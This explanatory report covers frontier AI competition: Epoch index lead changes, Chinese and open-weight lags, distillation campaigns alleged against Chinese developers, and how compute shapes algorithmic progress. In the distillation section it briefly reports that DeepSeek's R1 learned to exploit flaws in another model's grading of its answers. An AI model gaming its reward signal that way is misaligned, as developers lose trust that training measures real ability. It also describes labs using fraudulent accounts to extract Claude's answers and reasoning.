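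Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being excellent in its field, and that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. The best models' scores are also less certain than those of models somewhat below them, because few tests are hard enough. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's own use of the index, attributes the wide error bars on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to this shortage of hard tests. In Epoch AI's data, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record-holder in summer 2026, spans 6.4 points, or five and a half months of progress.

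### Who has held first place

Epoch AI does not appear to publish a count of lead changes. The tally below uses the highest score among all models released up to each date, based on Epoch AI's table of scores as of 1 September 2026. The last two rows use scores that Epoch AI reported in November.

| Leader | From | Model that took first place | Score | Margin over previous record | Days in first place |
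|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 216 |
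| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | At least 65 |
| OpenAI | By 30 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 5 | Roughly tied by 17 November |

OpenAI held first place for 82% of the time between March 2023 and mid-August 2026. None of its rivals' spells in first place that had ended by then lasted three months. No fourth developer took first place, though xAI came closest in July 2025, when its Grok 4 scored 0.6 points below the record.

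A developer that keeps improving can stay in first place after a rival matches its earlier model, so its time in first place can be longer than its lead over rivals. No rival matched GPT-4's score for almost 12 months. Anthropic matched GPT-5.2 Pro after about four months, but by then OpenAI had released two better models. Anthropic passed the last model in that run, GPT-5.5 Pro, after 47 days.

Most of these changes are too small to be certain. In eight of the nine up to June 2026, the 90% intervals of the old and new record-holders overlap. The exception came when o1-mini became the first reasoning model to set a record.

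Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates the index. When Claude Fable 5 took the record, ProPakistani reported its score as 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro's as 160, and both have since risen by more than a point. Whether the lead changed hands in December 2025 depends on which version of the data one uses. In Epoch AI's earlier data, which gave GPT-5.2 and its Pro version a single score, Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead by two points.

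Release dates also leave out leads held by unreleased models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. If the tally used the announcement date and the same score, Google's first spell in the lead would disappear, and there would be two fewer lead changes.

### What happened when reasoning models arrived

First place changed hands about as often around the arrival of reasoning models as it did over the whole period. It changed three times in the 12 months before o1-mini and o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, once on that day, and twice in the following 12 months. The average over the whole period to August 2026 was 2.6 changes a year.

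In September 2024, OpenAI led by 6.6 points, more than a year's progress at the earlier pace. It then kept first place for over six months, although DeepSeek responded quickly.

Reasoning models put OpenAI back in the lead at a time when it was behind on non-reasoning models. Among non-reasoning models, first place went from Anthropic to Google in September 2024, back to Anthropic in October and to Google again in December. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in November 2024 was almost five points behind Anthropic's best. OpenAI regained first place in this group only in February 2025, with GPT-4.5.

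This comparison may overstate how much o1 helped OpenAI, because OpenAI might have built a better ordinary model if it had not been working on o1. The shift to reasoning models changed the order of the leading developers but did not replace them. It is the only paradigm shift that the index covers, because the transformer and GPT-3 came before the record begins, and one case cannot establish what shifts usually do.

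### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

According to Epoch AI data through December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The newer scores extend this to mid-August 2026, with each lag measured from an American record to the first Chinese model that reached it. Chinese developers had matched 15 of these records by then, after an average of 7.0 months. The longest lag was 18 months, for GPT-4, though DeepSeek-V2 fell only 1.6 points short after 14 months. The table gives the lags since reasoning models arrived, leaving out the minor Pro upgrades to o3 and GPT-5.

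| American record | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Zhipu AI) | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 6.0 |
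| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 5.3 |

The lag was short just after the shift, grew to more than nine months for o3, and then fell to about six months. The initial short lag and its growth fit Amodei's prediction that gaps would narrow while reasoning training was cheap and widen as spending rose, but the later narrowing does not. Small differences in score can also change the lag substantially. Qwen3-235B-Thinking beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.1 points, and a slightly lower score would have lengthened that lag by about two months.

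In mid-August, no Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which was more than five months old. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5. By November, the highest American score had risen by almost 12 points, so the capability gap will have widened unless Chinese developers improved as quickly.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have followed a similar path. Epoch AI's newer scores, combined with its earlier labels for which models were open, show that an open model took 16 months to match GPT-4, four to match o1-mini and seven to match o1. At the end of 2025, no model labelled as open had matched o3, which was then more than eight months old. The newer data don't label open models, but most of the strongest ones are Chinese, so the open-weight lag in mid-2026 was probably at least as long as the Chinese lag of about six months. Epoch AI also cites some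 evidence that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, so the true lag may be longer.

### Whether developers catch up where they are weak

Raman and colleagues looked for catching up within particular skills, using LMArena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They examined 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers got a new top-rated model. For each, they compared the old and new models in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and fitted this equation:

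improvement = β × gap + developer's average in the category + category's average that quarter + error

The gap is how far the old model trailed the best rival in that category. The estimated catch-up coefficient, β, was 0.48, so if a developer was 10 points further behind than the two averages would predict, its next model typically improved by an extra 4.8 points. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

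Regression to the mean could produce part of this result. Suppose a model's true rating is 1400 but unlucky votes lower it to 1390. Its measured gap is then 10 points too large, and so is its successor's measured improvement, even if the developer has not caught up.

Raman and colleagues corrected for voting noise using LMArena's error estimates, which lowered their main estimate, β, only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes into random halves and rated the same models on each half. Any apparent improvement between halves had to be noise, and it produced a slope of 0.099, about a fifth of the main estimate. That check covered only four months and three of the eight categories, but it suggests that voting noise cannot explain most of the effect.

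Neither check rules out the possibility that a developer released one unusually weak model and then returned to its usual standard. A model might really be weak at mathematics, for example, because something went wrong in training. Another of their regressions supports this explanation. When an old model was 10 points weaker than usual, its successor was only 3.6 points weaker, but a stronger rival did not predict a stronger successor. Developers therefore seem to recover from their own weak results, which is different from closing in on the leader.

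Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between LMArena's top model and its tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. A model 100 points behind wins about 36% of comparisons against the leader. On the ECI, however, the gap between the United States and China did not shrink. It was 3 points when DeepSeek released R1 and 5 points in August 2026. One possible reason for the difference is that LMArena's users often ask questions that many models now answer well, so their votes no longer separate the best models from the rest.

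### The standing in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI's newsletter two days later gave it a record score of 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point margin equals about four months of progress at the recent pace and is the largest known at a change of leader since o1-mini. Epoch AI's trend had implied a score of roughly 164 to 174 for a record-setting model that week, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range.

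The lead did not last. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

Whether Google took the lead depends on the index. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October, which put Google briefly in the lead that autumn. On Epoch AI's index, Google had not led since December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra held the record until Fable 5.2 broke it.

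## How methods and capabilities pass from leaders to followers

Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind American ones with far less compute, partly because followers do not have to rediscover everything the leaders know. They learn methods from published papers, from people who change employers, and from news that something works. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, instead passes on an ability without the method that produced it.

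### Papers, code and downloadable models

Anyone can use a published method as soon as it appears, and a detailed paper also spares readers some failed experiments. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, DeepSeek reported that PPO, an older training algorithm, did considerably worse than GRPO at mathematics with its usual settings but almost as well after DeepSeek changed one of them. A rival that had tried only the usual settings might have wrongly blamed the algorithm. DeepSeek also found that when it relied too long on another model's judgement of R1's answers, R1 learned to exploit flaws in that judgement, so DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Because programming websites keep their test cases private, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated new ones, and the paper includes the prompt it used.

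Leaders can read the same papers as followers and use the models that followers give away. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American laboratory Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, so an American laboratory that obeys those terms can learn more freely from a Chinese model than from an American one.

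### People who change employer

Researchers who change employers can pass on what papers leave out, such as which ideas failed, but this helps only developers that can attract them. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, is the clearest example of this transfer. Hiring matters less when the method is public, as the transformer was when OpenAI adopted it.

Epoch AI notes that people often leave laboratories with a lot of compute for ones with less, such as OpenAI for Mistral, but also move the other way, especially from universities to industry. It does not estimate how many months a recruit saves the new employer. Employees can also take documents with them. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*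 (2026).

### Knowing that something works

The best-documented example of copying from hints comes from biology. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a competition to predict proteins' three-dimensional shapes from their chemical sequences. DeepMind published the method only in July 2021. The same day, a mostly academic team published a similar system, RoseTTAFold, which it had built in about seven months from what DeepMind had outlined at the CASP14 conference.

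Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list the five ideas they had to work with:

- Start from the sequences of related proteins, rather than from statistics calculated from them.
- Use attention to relate distant parts of a protein.
- Pass information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein.
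- Refine the positions of the atoms directly.
- Train the whole system together.

The team had to work out the rest by trying many ways of connecting the parts. Its best design added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which AlphaFold 2 handled only at the end.

RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹, based on an assumption about how fast the RoseTTAFold team's 64 chips ran. Baek and colleagues, who built RoseTTAFold, thought its lower score might be due to a shortage of chip memory, which limited the size of their models. They also noted that DeepMind had used several GPUs for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about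 ten minutes on one GPU after an initial database search.

This team was unusually well placed to follow. Its laboratory had come second at CASP14, the protein structures it trained on were public, and it had an outline of the method as well as the knowledge that accurate prediction was possible. The case shows that the nearest rival can come close to the leader's results from such an outline, but a weaker team with the same outline might have made no progress.

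Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others commit serious effort. DeepSeek's response to o1 partly fits this description. News of a success reaches everyone immediately, but it is most useful to developers that already have the skills and resources and only doubted that the effort would be worthwhile.

### What distillation can transfer

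In the original form of distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal enough of these probabilities, so rivals train on the text the models generate instead.

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples (roughly 4 billion tokens) prepared with R1. The table gives the scores Epoch AI collected from this experiment. MATH is a set of mathematics problems that are easier than those on the AIME exam.

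| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but only slightly more than a third on AIME. On GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, it did only a little better than guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH.

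Distillation probably saves less compute when the student must learn a broad range of abilities. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models are worse at recalling facts. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI infers that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the teacher's full range of abilities.

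Distillation also covers only part of the training. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that reinforcement learning needs a model's own attempts, which another model cannot supply, and that generating them accounts for most of the cost. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that examples from another model are most useful for getting a model started in an unfamiliar field, and that it still needs a lot of training afterward. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows.

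### The allegations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. The company does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Abilities that Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
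| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start collecting examples almost as soon as a model is released, though it still has to train its own model on them.

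In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. This was more than the other three campaigns combined. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of running distillation campaigns: those four, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu AI). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of about $6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

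The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred this and offered no direct evidence of state direction. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

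A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but it defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

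### How much distillation explains

A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found the same disagreement in private. An American official said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

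Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other records, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to build a training set for one of Alibaba's larger models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of chips because once an American model has answered a hard question, a Chinese team can reuse the answer in training.

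The alleged campaigns differ greatly in size. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully, but considers DeepSeek's share negligible. He may be too dismissive, because DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are almost a fifth of the number of examples used to teach the Qwen models to reason. But DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model.

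Some details of the American agencies' account also fit poorly with release dates. According to SecureWorld's summary, the agencies wrote that DeepSeek's campaign had contributed to V3 and R1. But most of the American models they listed as sources, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1 and could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also named Claude Fable 5 as a source for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out about five weeks after Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3.

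The available evidence suggests that borrowed data is probably one of several reasons followers catch up, rather than the main one. R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples, and American followers matched GPT-4 in 9 to 12 months without being accused of copying it. However, nobody outside the companies that borrowed data knows how much worse their models would be without it. Finding out would require training the same model with and without that data.

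### Whether copying makes up for less compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by using it more efficiently. Such a developer could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these would narrow the gap only if it helped that developer more than it helped the leaders.

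Epoch AI doubts that invention favours poorer developers, because rich laboratories can run more experiments. Leaders and followers copy each other, but followers still have a lot to work out themselves. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Distillation does favour poorer developers, but Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it reduces the compute they need severalfold, not tenfold. It therefore concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might change that.

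The conclusion is reasonable for the gap in resources, but it understates how much copying shortens the follower's lag. Even when leader and follower copy each other, the follower can gain more because it has more to learn. Suppose the leader's compute and methods together improve its training tenfold a year, with methods contributing a factor of three, and the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute.

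| What the follower has | Overall disadvantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's methods from six months ago | 17-fold | 15 months |
| The leader's current methods | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Current methods and a threefold saving from distillation | 3.3-fold | 6 months |

These growth rates are invented, so it isn't evidence of anything that the last row resembles China's actual lag. In this example, copying cuts the lag by more than half while the leader still has ten times the compute. Once the follower knows everything the leader knows, copying can't shorten the lag any further.

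Opinions differ on whether distillation could ever put a follower ahead. Chan quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models. Lambert disagrees, citing a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than its larger Opus. Lambert attributes Sonnet's lead largely to distillation from Opus. But Anthropic could distill from unreleased versions of Opus, which outside rivals could not access.

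### What would slow transfer at the next shift

The leader could publish nothing about its method. It could also hide its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1 and Google later did with Gemini. Lambert thinks it is very hard to train on answers without the reasoning behind them. Followers have tried to get around this. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

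Keeping the model itself private would be a stronger barrier, because nobody can distill a model they can't use. But the developer would give up revenue, and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory would stop selling access. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access would set some Chinese laboratories back only temporarily, and would hurt independent ones more than large technology companies that have plenty of their own data.

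Developers can take a middle course by selling access to their models while trying to catch those who copy them. The American agencies recommended secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers, which could also harm honest customers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that models built on distillation may not keep their abilities as detection improves, according to Axios. If Anthropic's allegations are right, detection has not yet stopped distillation, since Alibaba's campaign began two months after Anthropic had described its new defences.

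There is little evidence that keeping the details of a method secret has slowed rivals down. They matched GPT-4 slightly faster than GPT-3, whose method was published, and matched o1 faster still. They might have caught up even sooner if OpenAI had published the details of GPT-4 and o1, but there is no comparable case to test this.

Secrecy about whether a method works at all seems to have been more effective, since no rival released a reasoning model until OpenAI had done so. This evidence is weak, though, because others might have been slow to see the potential of published methods such as GRPO. Secrets that never came out are also missing from the record. If a developer were using an unknown method today, outsiders would see only that its models were better, and might attribute that to compute or talent.

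## Whether large compute holdings help in every paradigm

A developer with ten times its rivals' compute can train bigger models and test more ideas, but how much this helps depends on the method. Some methods improve much faster than others as training runs grow, and some important ideas took very little compute to test.

### Methods that improve with scale

The compute-equivalent gain from a new method can depend on the size of the training run. People usually quote a single number, such as the tenfold gain from reasoning training, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function, f(C), where C is the number of operations the old method needs to reach some level of performance. The new method needs C / f(C) operations to reach the same level. For example, if f(10²²) is 50, the new method needs only 2 × 10²⁰ operations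 to match a run of 10²² with the old one. An inventor with a fiftieth of the leader's compute could then match the leader's performance, but only until the leader adopted the method.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a small modern transformer, swapping individual components for older versions and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9.

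They then trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes. They estimated that 1.9 of the loss was unavoidable and fitted a curve to the rest:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring this excess loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. A transformer with components from around 2017 improved almost as steeply as the modern one, so the dependence on scale came mainly from the basic design rather than later refinements.

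Suppose the gain grows in proportion to X^b, where X is the compute a developer puts into the new method. Ten times as much compute is then worth 10 × 10^b, or 10^(1+b), times as much under the old method. The fitted curves give b = 0.093 / 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so a tenfold advantage in training transformers is worth a 24-fold advantage in training LSTMs. (The function f(C) uses the old method's compute instead. Its exponent is about 0.28 and the formula becomes 10^(1/(1−b)), but the answer is the same.)

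The 24-fold figure can mislead, because no serious rival still trains LSTMs. If both developers use transformers, the richer one still has only ten times as much compute, but the capability gap is wider than if both used LSTMs. The richer developer's excess loss is 19% lower than its rival's with transformers, compared with 14% with LSTMs. The time lag need not change. If each developer's compute grows fourfold a year, the poorer one reaches the richer one's current scale in about 20 months with either design.

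Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, the total gain over an LSTM would be about 3,360-fold. Switching to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and text contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The first two gains both depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

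That is a very long extrapolation from the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters and took roughly 10¹⁷ operations to train, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 figure. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain of between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations. LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across these variations, but the exact percentage is very uncertain.

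The experiments also left out improvements in training data. The online post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives a possible example of their effect. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two open model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. This was despite DeepMind following OpenAI's mistaken advice about model size, and nothing in Gopher's published algorithm obviously explains the difference. A laboratory's data and unpublished know-how can apparently help as much as a tenfold advantage in compute.

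Other methods probably depend on scale too. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, which grow with compute. Forethought suspects that the gain from reinforcement learning, which works badly on weak models, also grows with compute, though nobody has measured its f(C). Other gains shrink as compute grows, so they help developers with less compute most. For example, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought also cites, found that removing low-quality text helps small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best to keep everything.

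### How much compute a discovery takes

A method that works best in huge training runs may still take little compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates from the original papers how much compute each took to develop. The table lists four. For comparison, one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second.

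| Innovation | What it does | Total operations | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Processes all the words of a text in parallel | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the training of one model over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Calculates attention with less use of slow memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

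At the prices DeepSeek paid in 2024, all the experiments in the transformer paper would cost less than $100.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. They could still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, because a way of coordinating many chips can't be tested on just a few. For the other 27 innovations, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The performance that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must have been spending more. But the compute for notable training runs grew about fourfold a year, so the compute needed to invent a method was falling relative to the compute needed to use it at the frontier.

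Barnett also estimated that a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have blocked only about half the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett infers from this that American export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of new algorithms in rival countries. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those using more than negligible compute will need 10²⁴ operations. That much compute would cost about $2 million at DeepSeek's prices, which many followers could afford.

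However, the catalogue leaves out much of the compute used in research. It counts the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, but not the failed ideas before it or the larger tests that later convinced developers to use it. It also leaves out anything closed laboratories have not published. Barnett therefore calls the figures a lower bound on the compute used, but not on the compute required, since researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully.

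Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only a small part of this went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

Having more compute for experiments should speed up research, but less than proportionally. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed:

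speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under the assumed exponents, ten times as much compute makes progress 2.8 times as fast with the same researchers, and a rival without that compute would need 6.6 times as much labour to keep up. That labour can come from people or AI, although AI-driven research took only about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The exponents fit steady progress better than the discovery of a new paradigm, where a single good idea may matter more than the number of experiments.

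Large experiments can also reveal improvements that don't show up in small ones. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would obviously have beaten an LSTM at today's scale, so its inventors would have needed less skill to recognise it. But the transformer was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, a scale any university could have afforded. The Chinchilla rule was harder to find. It does about as well as OpenAI's earlier rule at around 10²⁰ operations and does better only in larger runs, so a small laboratory had little reason to suspect that the earlier rule was wrong.

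### Why Anthropic needs so many chips

Kaplan confirmed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. The figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It may not count against the importance of compute, because Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the figure applies only to "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The disclosure therefore does not establish that Anthropic's best models took little compute to train.

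Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending is consistent with that. Josh You of Epoch AI reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At DeepSeek's prices, Anthropic could do a run of 10²⁶ operations every month for about 6% of what it was spending, leaving the rest for experiments, failed runs and serving customers.

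IT之家 reported that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do. Anthropic may therefore be using its compute for experiments that improve its methods, rather than for larger final runs. If so, counting the operations used to train a developer's best model would understate how much its chips had helped. A simpler explanation would be that Anthropic has unusually good researchers, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish the two.

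### What xAI's chips bought

xAI is the closest thing to a test of whether a newcomer can buy its way to the frontier. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023. The next year it built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 H100s in 122 days, and it then set about doubling the number of chips. It released Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 3 took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly ten times its speculative estimate for o1. Grok 3 beat o1, and in July Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

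xAI therefore got close to the front in less than two and a half years, but by November 2026 it had still never held first place on that index. It also seems to have got less from each operation than the leaders did. A week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it said had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Grok 3 was far ahead on the AIME mathematics exam but only two points ahead on GPQA Diamond, after at least four times as much training. Some observers concluded that xAI had used compute to make up for inefficient methods.

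Chips can be moved from one training method to another more easily than most assets. The shift to reasoning models came while xAI was building up its supply of chips, and it did not make them less useful, since about half of Grok 4's training compute went to reinforcement learning.

xAI is not a clean test, because it also hired experienced researchers from established laboratories and could learn from published methods. It also had to know how to use the chips. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that as chips get faster and developers divide training among more of them, it takes a great deal of engineering just to keep the same proportion of their capacity busy. Meta's far larger supply of chips had not kept it ahead of DeepSeek on reasoning models, either. Money for chips can apparently bring a capable team close to the frontier,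 but it has not been enough to put either company in the lead.

### A method that needs one gaming GPU

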